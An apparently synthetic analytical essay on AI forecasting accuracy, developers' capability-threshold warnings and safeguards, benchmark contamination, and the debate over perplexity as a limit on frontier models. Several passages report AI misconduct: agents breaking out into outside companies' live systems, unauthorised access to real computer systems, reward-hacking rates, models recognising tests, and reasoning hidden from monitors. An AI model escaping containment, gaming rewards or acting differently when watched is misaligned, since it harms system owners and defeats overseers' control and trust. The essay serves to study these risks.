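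By mid-August, AI had clearly completed two of the 80% tasks, including the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and probably a third. It had arguably completed one of the 20% tasks, the mathematics for a paper in a top journal, but was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. But a calibrated forecaster would expect about four of the 80% tasks and one of the 20% tasks to be done by the end of the year, so these forecasts could still prove well calibrated.

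*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, erred the other way. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that the scenario's measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. That figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave 75%, and their median was 84%. A preliminary update in July raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

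The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as predicted. Its revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was on pace (1.04 times the prediction) compared with the intended curve, but well behind (0.66 times) compared with the curve in the published graph, which contained an error.

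*AI 2027* described the path its writers thought most likely, but their median dates were later. Progress slower than the scenario therefore doesn't make their probabilities wrong. By August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. That milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

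In November, after METR reported its findings about Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this would probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They inferred from METR's estimates that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. If METR's uncertain estimates are right, a group that expects faster progress than almost anyone else underestimated how much AI would speed it up.

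In April, their dates had already moved earlier, with Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation going from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the dates moved slightly earlier again. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction may be reacting too slowly to news. But if each revision were equally likely to move the dates earlier or later, three in a row would still go the same way a quarter of the time.

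### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared many of these forecasts with events up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic: developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

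Todd also graded forecasts made as a member of the expert panel from August 2025. One was that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents had expected 40% by the end of 2025, so Todd's forecast was more cautious than theirs despite coming more than half a year later. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd expected a best score of 23% by the end of 2026 but reports that it was already 53% at the end of 2025.

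Results were within Todd's stated intervals for three of five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred. One of the three, a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026, may still prove too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by then, and the two companies passed that figure by July.

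The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. That forecast gets a good score, 0.16, although most of those experts were presumably surprised by how soon it happened. Scores on yes-or-no questions with distant deadlines don't measure how badly forecasters misjudged the pace.

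### Trend lines and human judgment

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical forecaster's, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat the trend rule. This comparison covers all 38 questions that had resolved, many about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so it doesn't show that trend lines predict AI benchmarks better than people do. The earlier comparison between AI Digest's respondents and the curves from Pimpale and colleagues covered only three benchmarks, too few to settle the question.

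Time horizons allow a more direct test. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the expert panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Extending METR's older doubling time of seven months from the start of the survey also gives 3.4 hours, while the more recent doubling time of 4.3 months gives 5.8 hours.

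The panel's median forecasts matched the slower trend, whether or not its members calculated it. On 8 May, more than seven months before the forecast date, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, nearly reaching those medians. Todd had forecast 6 hours, close to the faster trend.

On FrontierMath, a trend line's forecast depends heavily on where the line starts. On the log-odds scale, a line from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025 reaches about 87% by mid-September 2026, not far below the actual 94%. If the line starts instead from the 24% that OpenAI reported for o3 in December 2024, it reaches only 54%. Both results are closer to the actual score than a forecast of 32%, but both lines use the year-end score, which someone forecasting in August 2025 did not have.

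Trend lines also did well at predicting when AI would become good at forecasting. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions for testing AI forecasters. People who extended trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027 (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably drawn level with the best human forecasters on this benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Drawing level here means that the remaining difference was too small to detect, not that it was zero.

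### Is underestimation general?

Older forecasts don't show the same bias. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. The superforecasters and experts who underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament were also too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram by 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide capture from the air as there was.

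Recent AI forecasts have also been too high in some areas. The AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI would speed up software research by the end of 2025.

The largest underestimates mostly involve benchmarks with low starting scores, such as MATH at 7%, while SWE-bench Verified was already at 55% to 72% when people overestimated its future scores. This fits Todd's admitted mistake of judging progress in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71, almost as large as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81) and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12% (0.20). Someone who sees the rise from 2% to 4% as only a two-point gain will expect too little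 from the next year. Near the top, the same habit leads people to expect too much, because each further point takes more progress.

Forecasts of dates also make underestimation of AI progress look more common than it is. A prediction that something will happen in 2050 could prove too late tomorrow, but it can't prove too early until 2050. The biosecurity experts' error about when AI would match top virologists was discovered within months, while an equally large error in the other direction would have taken many years to discover. Underestimates therefore appear in the record first, even if forecasters have no bias. Questions about the score on a fixed date avoid this problem, so they deserve more weight.

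### Correcting for past errors

A forecaster might still want to adjust new forecasts for the bias in old ones. AI Digest's four percentage-score benchmarks are a small test of how well this works. For each benchmark, the table shows the ratio of the actual gain in log-odds over the year to the gain that the median respondent forecast. The corrected forecast is the forecast gain multiplied by the average ratio for the other three benchmarks, which simulates applying a correction learned from those three to a new one.

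| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.69 | 94% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.93 | 63% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.37 | 67% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.01 | 68% |

The correction improves forecasts on OSWorld, makes little difference on Cybench and worsens them on the other two benchmarks. It raises the average error from 10 points to 16, or to only 11 with the higher starting scores that applied after o3's announcement.

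Across these four results, progress was on average 1.25 times as fast as forecast, with a standard error of 0.27, which isn't enough to show that the forecasts were biased. Correcting by the full 1.25 would be overfitting. A forecaster whose prior for the ratio had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25 should apply about half the correction, a factor of 1.12.

Fixing the reasoning behind a forecast seems safer than adjusting the final number for past bias. Todd gives a second reason for predicting progress that was too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between it and the older one. A forecaster can fix both mistakes directly by working in log-odds and giving the recent trend an explicit weight. Todd had done both by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards. Adding a general bias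 correction as well would correct for the same mistakes twice.

Cotra similarly doubts that long-range forecasts should be moved mechanically because short-range milestones came early. The milestones in *Hurtling through 2026* were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI. A correction based on such tasks might not apply to work that is vague or hard to check.

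For a warning, uncertainty about forecast bias matters more than the average bias. The track record of past forecasts is a good reason to include some chance of much faster growth, as the earlier worked example did, but it doesn't justify multiplying every forecast by a fixed factor.

### Forecasters who expect slower progress

Some forecasters still expect transformative AI to take decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert puts the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The definition is demanding, since the system must outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work and cost at most five times as much.

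When Epoch AI analysed the 2025 survey, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, had publicly argued for timelines of several decades. He and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagreed mostly about how much benchmarks mean, and much less about how fast scores would rise. Someone with Erdil's view can forecast every benchmark correctly and still expect general automation to be far off.

Good benchmark forecasts do little to settle disagreements about AI timelines and long-term risk. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as those who expected it later (p = 0.39). In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

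Economic measures come closer to testing Erdil's view, but the results so far are mixed. AI revenue has exceeded nearly every forecast. *AI 2027*, for example, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

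The panel's forecasts of slower benchmark progress will be tested sooner. Its median expert gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster gave the same odds for 2028. That horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and even at the old doubling time of seven months it would reach eight hours by about February 2027.

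## Whether developers' threshold warnings came in time

Developers' warnings should be better informed than outside forecasts, because developers test early versions of a model during training, while outside forecasters have to wait for published scores. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI warned three times between them that models were close to a capability threshold, and each time the company switched on stronger safeguards within five months. In all three cases the company acted because it couldn't rule the capability out, so the safeguards don't show that the models had it.

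### Anthropic's warning about its next model

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or use weapons of mass destruction. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published on 24 February 2025, the company judged its new model well short of this threshold but saw a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

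The evidence was mixed. In two trials, participants had 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 24% and 27%, respectively, and those who also had Claude averaged 50% and 57%, about 2.1 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk. No participant produced a convincing plan free of critical mistakes. The model scored 69.7% on a set of virology tasks that it did by itself. Anthropic would have ruled the capability out below 50% and ruled it in above 80%.

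*AI and Biological Risk*, a forecasting post that draws on criticism by Epoch AI, points out that if scores stop at 100%, a group that starts at about 25% can improve at most fourfold. The trial could then never have shown the fivefold uplift that Anthropic considered a significant risk.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards. It had not determined whether the model needed them, but could no longer rule this out (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The uplift ratio had risen to 2.53, still within the acceptable range. Anthropic based its decision on clearly better results in other tests and on reports from outside testers, some of whom found the model qualitatively different from any they had tried. If the ratio had kept rising at the same pace, it would have passed 2.8 about two months later, but two noisy results are too few to establish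 a trend.

After the February warning, Anthropic decided to protect its next flagship model whether or not tests showed a need. It trained classifiers, AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones, and paid outsiders to try to bypass them. It also limited how much data could leave its network and required two people to authorise sensitive actions. Some of this work had begun before the warning, so the company had more time to prepare than the public did.

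### OpenAI's warnings about biology

One day after Anthropic's warning, OpenAI wrote in its *Deep research System Card* that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected them to cross its High threshold "in the near future".

Some of the tests used to support this warning were already too easy. The best version of deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, scored 62% on a virology troubleshooting test, but the much older GPT-4o had already scored above the average human baseline of 40%. On a harder test, which asked for written corrections to faulty laboratory protocols, deep research scored 28% and the median expert scored 42%.

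On 18 June 2025, OpenAI gave a firmer warning in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), saying it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold. It had already added early versions of its safeguards, including constant monitoring for suspicious biological requests, to models it still rated below that threshold, such as o3. It also planned a biodefence summit for July.

On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High. Yet the model did no better than earlier ones on the virology test and scored below the median expert on the protocol test. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* concluded that it performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. The clearest evidence of improvement came from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group. In its test, the agent answered four of ten very hard biology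 questions correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually failed and that depended on searching the literature, so the comparison favoured a model with better search.

OpenAI's stated reason, given in the release's system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, was that recent improvements might each look minor but could together carry a model over the threshold. This is a sensible rule for a developer that releases models every few months. It also means that no particular score marked the crossing, so an outsider following the benchmarks could not have predicted the date.

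### OpenAI's warnings about hacking

The next warning was based on a much steeper trend. The score of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. That month, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* said that OpenAI expected models to cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". On 10 December, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) added that the company was planning as though each new model could reach that threshold.

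Combining those scores with earlier ones would have hidden the trend, because OpenAI had replaced its challenges with harder ones in July, which lowered models' scores by roughly 30% to 50%. In February, deep research had solved 47% of the old professional-level challenges without browsing, so a reader who compared that with GPT-5's 27% might have thought progress had reversed.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's test thresholds. The tests were professional capture-the-flag challenges, complete attacks on a simulated network, and CVE-Bench, which measures how consistently a model can exploit known types of flaw in web applications. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High, so the result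 meant only that it could no longer rule High out.

The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. It scored 87% on CVE-Bench, and the new model scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The December warning had cited rapidly rising scores on capture-the-flag challenges, but the two models did equally well on these. The warning was right that a High classification was near, but the scores it cited had stopped rising by the time OpenAI made the decision.

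### Google DeepMind's alerts and AISI's growth rate

Google DeepMind issues official warnings through the alert thresholds described earlier. Its February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, reports that both this model and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, but neither provided enough uplift to reach the critical level. Google DeepMind measures this uplift partly by cost. For its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, staff worked with specialists to estimate what each step of several major attacks had cost and how much AI could reduce that cost.

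An alert that stays on from one model to the next can still be right, since it only means that the critical level may be close, but it becomes less informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro, yet both got the same label, and Google DeepMind doesn't publish the scores that would show how far the newer model was from the critical level.

AISI has no thresholds of its own to warn about and instead publishes a rate of progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. To turn this rate into a warning, someone has to choose a task length that would be dangerous. If models can now do one-hour tasks and the danger begins at eight hours, the capability is three doublings, or two years, away. If later models showed that the doubling time was really four months, the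 date would move a year closer, but no forecast would be recorded as having failed because AISI published only the rate. Anyone relying on the rate should therefore record the date it implied at the time.

### The dated record

The table includes OpenAI's announcements about Astra, described earlier, because this is the only case in which a company later declared that a model had definitely met the threshold.

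| Warning | What followed | Lead time | Preparation in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 24 February 2025: the next model may need ASL-3 | May 2025: could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4 | About 3 months | Classifiers, rewards for finding weaknesses, tighter security |
| OpenAI, 25 February 2025: High in biology "in the near future" | 17 July 2025: treated ChatGPT agent as High | Under 5 months | Monitoring and other safeguards, tried out on models such as o3 |
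| OpenAI, 18 June 2025: upcoming models will reach High in biology | As above | 29 days | Plans for a biodefence summit |
| OpenAI, November 2025: High in cybersecurity "in the near future" | 5 February 2026: treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High | 2 to 3 months | See next row |
| OpenAI, 10 December 2025: each new model could be High | As above | 57 days | Special access for trusted defenders, monitoring |
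| OpenAI, 7 August 2026: cannot rule out Critical for Astra | 1 September 2026: Astra met the threshold | 25 days | More tests, much work on Astra paused |
| Google DeepMind, with Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025): cyber alert threshold reached | February 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro still below the critical level | At least 3 months | Unspecified mitigations |
| AISI, December 2025: hacking task length doubles every 8 months | No threshold named | Cannot be calculated | |

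These lead times were long enough for the developers to add their own safeguards. Anthropic concluded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that ASL-3 had proved feasible. But a developer can delay a model's release until the safeguards are ready, so this is a weak test of whether the warning was early enough.

Other organisations have no such control. In February 2025, OpenAI encouraged stronger physical security for materials that could help make biological weapons, and in June it called for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. No country could complete such changes in five months, let alone 29 days. The power company in the earlier example needed a year to replace its control systems, longer than any completed lead time in the table.

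The lead times are also inexact and could be too long or too short. Most of the end dates are release dates, so any danger inside the company began earlier than the table suggests. But a company that turns on safeguards when it can't rule a capability out may be acting months before the capability arrives.

### Why ordinary scoring fails

When a developer warns that its model will cross a capability threshold, the developer also decides whether the warning came true. By contrast, anyone with access to the model and the test can check a forecast that the model will score 80% on a benchmark by June. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry report, describes how member firms make these decisions themselves and acknowledges that setting and evaluating the thresholds can be difficult.

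Developers' decisions often leave it unclear whether a model reached a threshold or was only treated as if it had. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026), but the company's announcement said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reported a precaution as an official finding. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. More than a year after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still only "treating" new models as High, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*.

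Depending on how this ambiguity is resolved, the same forecast can score well or badly. *AI and Biological Risk* quotes forecasting platforms as giving a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system by the end of 2025, and a 65% chance that OpenAI would report a model at High or above for weapons of mass destruction. The post came out after GPT-5, when both companies had already switched on the safeguards. The table shows each forecast's Brier score (lower is better).

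| Forecast | If a precaution counts | If only a definite finding counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 37% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| OpenAI, 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |

Which forecast looks better depends entirely on the definition.

A warning can also be partly self-fulfilling. Once a company has announced that a threshold is near and built the safeguards, treating the next model as dangerous is easier, and waiting would look careless. A company that hasn't prepared has a reason to interpret the same results more leniently. A short interval between warning and classification may therefore reflect how ready the company was as much as how well it predicted.

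The warnings' wording makes failures even harder to detect. "Near future" has no end date, so both of OpenAI's 2025 warnings were right if it means six months, but the February warning about biology was wrong if it means three. "Substantial probability" could mean anything from 20% to 80%, as Kent found with a similar phrase. "Our next model" is also unclear, because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and judged that Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold.

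OpenAI also described the threshold differently in its warning than in its later decision. Under the December 2025 warning, a model could qualify by meaningfully assisting with complex, stealthy intrusions. To qualify under the February system card, a model had to remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations. A model that helps skilled attackers but can't work alone might meet only the first description.

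Finally, a list of warnings leaves out any that a company's staff considered but decided against, because outsiders cannot see them. A partial remedy is to record, for each threshold in every system card, whether the company expected to cross it soon. The deep research card then provides two forecasts. OpenAI expected to reach High soon in biology, and treated a model as High within five months. It made no such prediction for cybersecurity, where it took almost a year to treat a model as High. This is slight evidence of real foresight, since a company that warned about everything would not have distinguished the two.

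Even if all three 2025 warnings count as correct, that record is compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The warnings also came from two companies using similar tests during the same surge in capability, so they provide less evidence than three independent results would.

### False alarms and surprises

None of the warnings in the table is a clear false alarm, but a warning without a date is hard to prove false. The two biology warnings come closest. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI did not help novices complete the core tasks. This suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI switched on their safeguards before models gave novices much practical help, though the trial could have missed a modest effect.

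The precautions could still have been justified. Anthropic expected its classifiers to use moderately more computing power and block some legitimate requests, and it could switch the safeguards off if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 didn't need them. Because these drawbacks were so small, the cost–loss rule supports acting even if there was only a small probability that the safeguards were needed.

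Missing warnings are a more serious problem. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but Fortune (2025) found two weeks later that Google had still not published a safety report. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) of 9 May put off the detailed technical report until after the 2.5 models were generally available. That report (Google, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels. If it had reached one, the public would have learned of it only after months of using the model.

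The clearest surprise came in 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's research systems and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They combined previously unknown flaws with leaked passwords. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models".

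OpenAI had by then treated its models as High in cybersecurity for months, so it had correctly warned of the general danger. But it had designed the associated safeguards to stop outsiders from misusing the models, and it was not prepared for an attack by its own agents.

Similarly, Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Its current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no threshold warning could have come first. But Anthropic had noticed the trend much earlier. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) described tests on simulated networks of about 50 computers, in which models could not complete an attack alone but could when researchers gave them specialised tools. Anthropic predicted that better models might soon make some of those tools unnecessary, but it gave no date or probability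 and did not commit anyone to a response.

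## Keeping an indicator usable once decisions depend on it

Once a response depends on an indicator, people have a reason to influence that indicator. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If-then rules are exposed to this problem because, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy pointed out, they rely on accurate evaluations.

An indicator can also stop working without anyone trying to influence it. AI laws in California and New York identify frontier models partly by whether their training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less (reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Better algorithms had made each operation more productive. Anthropic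 has been asking since June for a cut-off ten times lower.

A binding rule also changes which errors to expect. Developers normally want high scores, which help sell their models, and inflated scores cause warnings to come too early. If a high score means a delay or an expensive safeguard, developers benefit from low scores instead, and warnings come too late.

### Leaked items and training for the test

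Contamination means that test items have leaked into a model's training data. If a model has memorised a share c of the items and can solve a share p of the others, its score is

c + (1 − c) × p

A model that can solve 40% of a test but has also memorised the answers to a quarter of it scores 55%. Memorisation has inflated its score by 0.61 on the log-odds scale. If the frontier gains one log-odds unit a year, the warning comes about seven months too early.

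If test items leak into training data once, scores jump on that benchmark but not on the others. A leak that grows with each new training set is harder to notice because it makes the trend steeper instead. Testers usually check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on public items with its scores on similar items they have kept secret. If a model scores 80% on 200 public items and 70% on 200 secret ones, the gap is 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a leak. With only 50 secret items, the same gap would be 1.4 standard errors. The secret items may also be harder, so testers should run an older model that could not have seen either set and subtract its gap from the newer model's.

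Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also help reveal cheating. Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. A score of 97% would suggest that it had memorised wrong answers.

The ideas needed to solve a task can leak, as well as the test items themselves. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* considers a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Some people use this contest to judge whether AI can do AI research. An agent may find a faster method itself or recall it from published papers and code, and its score doesn't distinguish the two. Testers need problems whose solutions nobody has published, because rewording the task won't stop an agent from recalling a known method.

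Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark, without using any of its items. The model then scores higher on that benchmark than its other results predict. The "Benchmaxx" model mentioned earlier is an extreme case. A new test of the same skill in a different format will reveal the problem, but secret items in the same format won't, because the training helps with those too.

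Training can also encourage the reward hacking that METR's staff check for. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan measured how often agents reward-hacked in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and above 10% for models from several other developers. These rates can't simply be subtracted from benchmark scores, because ordinary tasks may offer fewer chances to cheat. But they show that the same scoring program can inflate scores more for one developer's models than for another's.

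Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Testers check for this by comparing its test results with its behaviour in ordinary use, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes.

### OpenAI's case for perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a yardstick that uses no benchmark tasks at all. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity on a test text of N tokens is

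log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the same quantity as the pretraining loss discussed earlier, measured on text held out of training. Perplexity is exp(log-perplexity). A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

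OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on the company's own code. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

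On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

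Perplexity has advantages as an indicator. OpenAI has a single perplexity series running from GPT-3.5 to its newest model, a period in which many benchmarks were introduced and fell out of use. Developers can measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, and so before a model has learned to act as an agent. They also don't have to guess in advance which ability will be dangerous, whereas a hacking benchmark measures only hacking ability.

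The decline in the series also seems to have sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's data. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Starting from 0.732 in November, it would reach Pachocki's range between about February and March 2027 at the faster pace, but not until the spring of 2028 at the older one.

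But these dates only estimate when the measure will reach a given value, and nobody knows what a model at 0.70 will be able to do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Pachocki links 0.76 to mathematics only in hindsight.

Pachocki also concedes that the measure has an unknown floor, because no model can predict a text perfectly. This is the same problem as the unknown ceiling discussed earlier, but at the low end of the scale. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the removable error, which could mean a very large gain in ability. But if the floor is 0.71, no model will ever reach the range.

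### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Kaplan compared loss with scores on the AECI. Loss doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. Each company also measures loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

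| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one.

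The two measures also diverge in 2026, when loss bends sharply in OpenAI's series but the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, which perplexity does not measure.

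Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. As 机器之心 explains, a developer could make it look worse without weakening the finished model, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by adding other training goals. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so the developer gives up almost nothing by doing this. A developer who wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie.

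That contrast is convincing for models on sale, but less convincing for models that a developer does not release, because testers can lower an index score by putting less effort into elicitation and no customer would notice.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan supports this with results from Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Scores fall steadily with model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan notes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

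OpenAI worries more about the opposite danger. A model with lower loss can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that monitor models to improve too. The choice between limiting pretraining and limiting the finished model depends a good deal on which danger is greater, and neither company has shown which one is.

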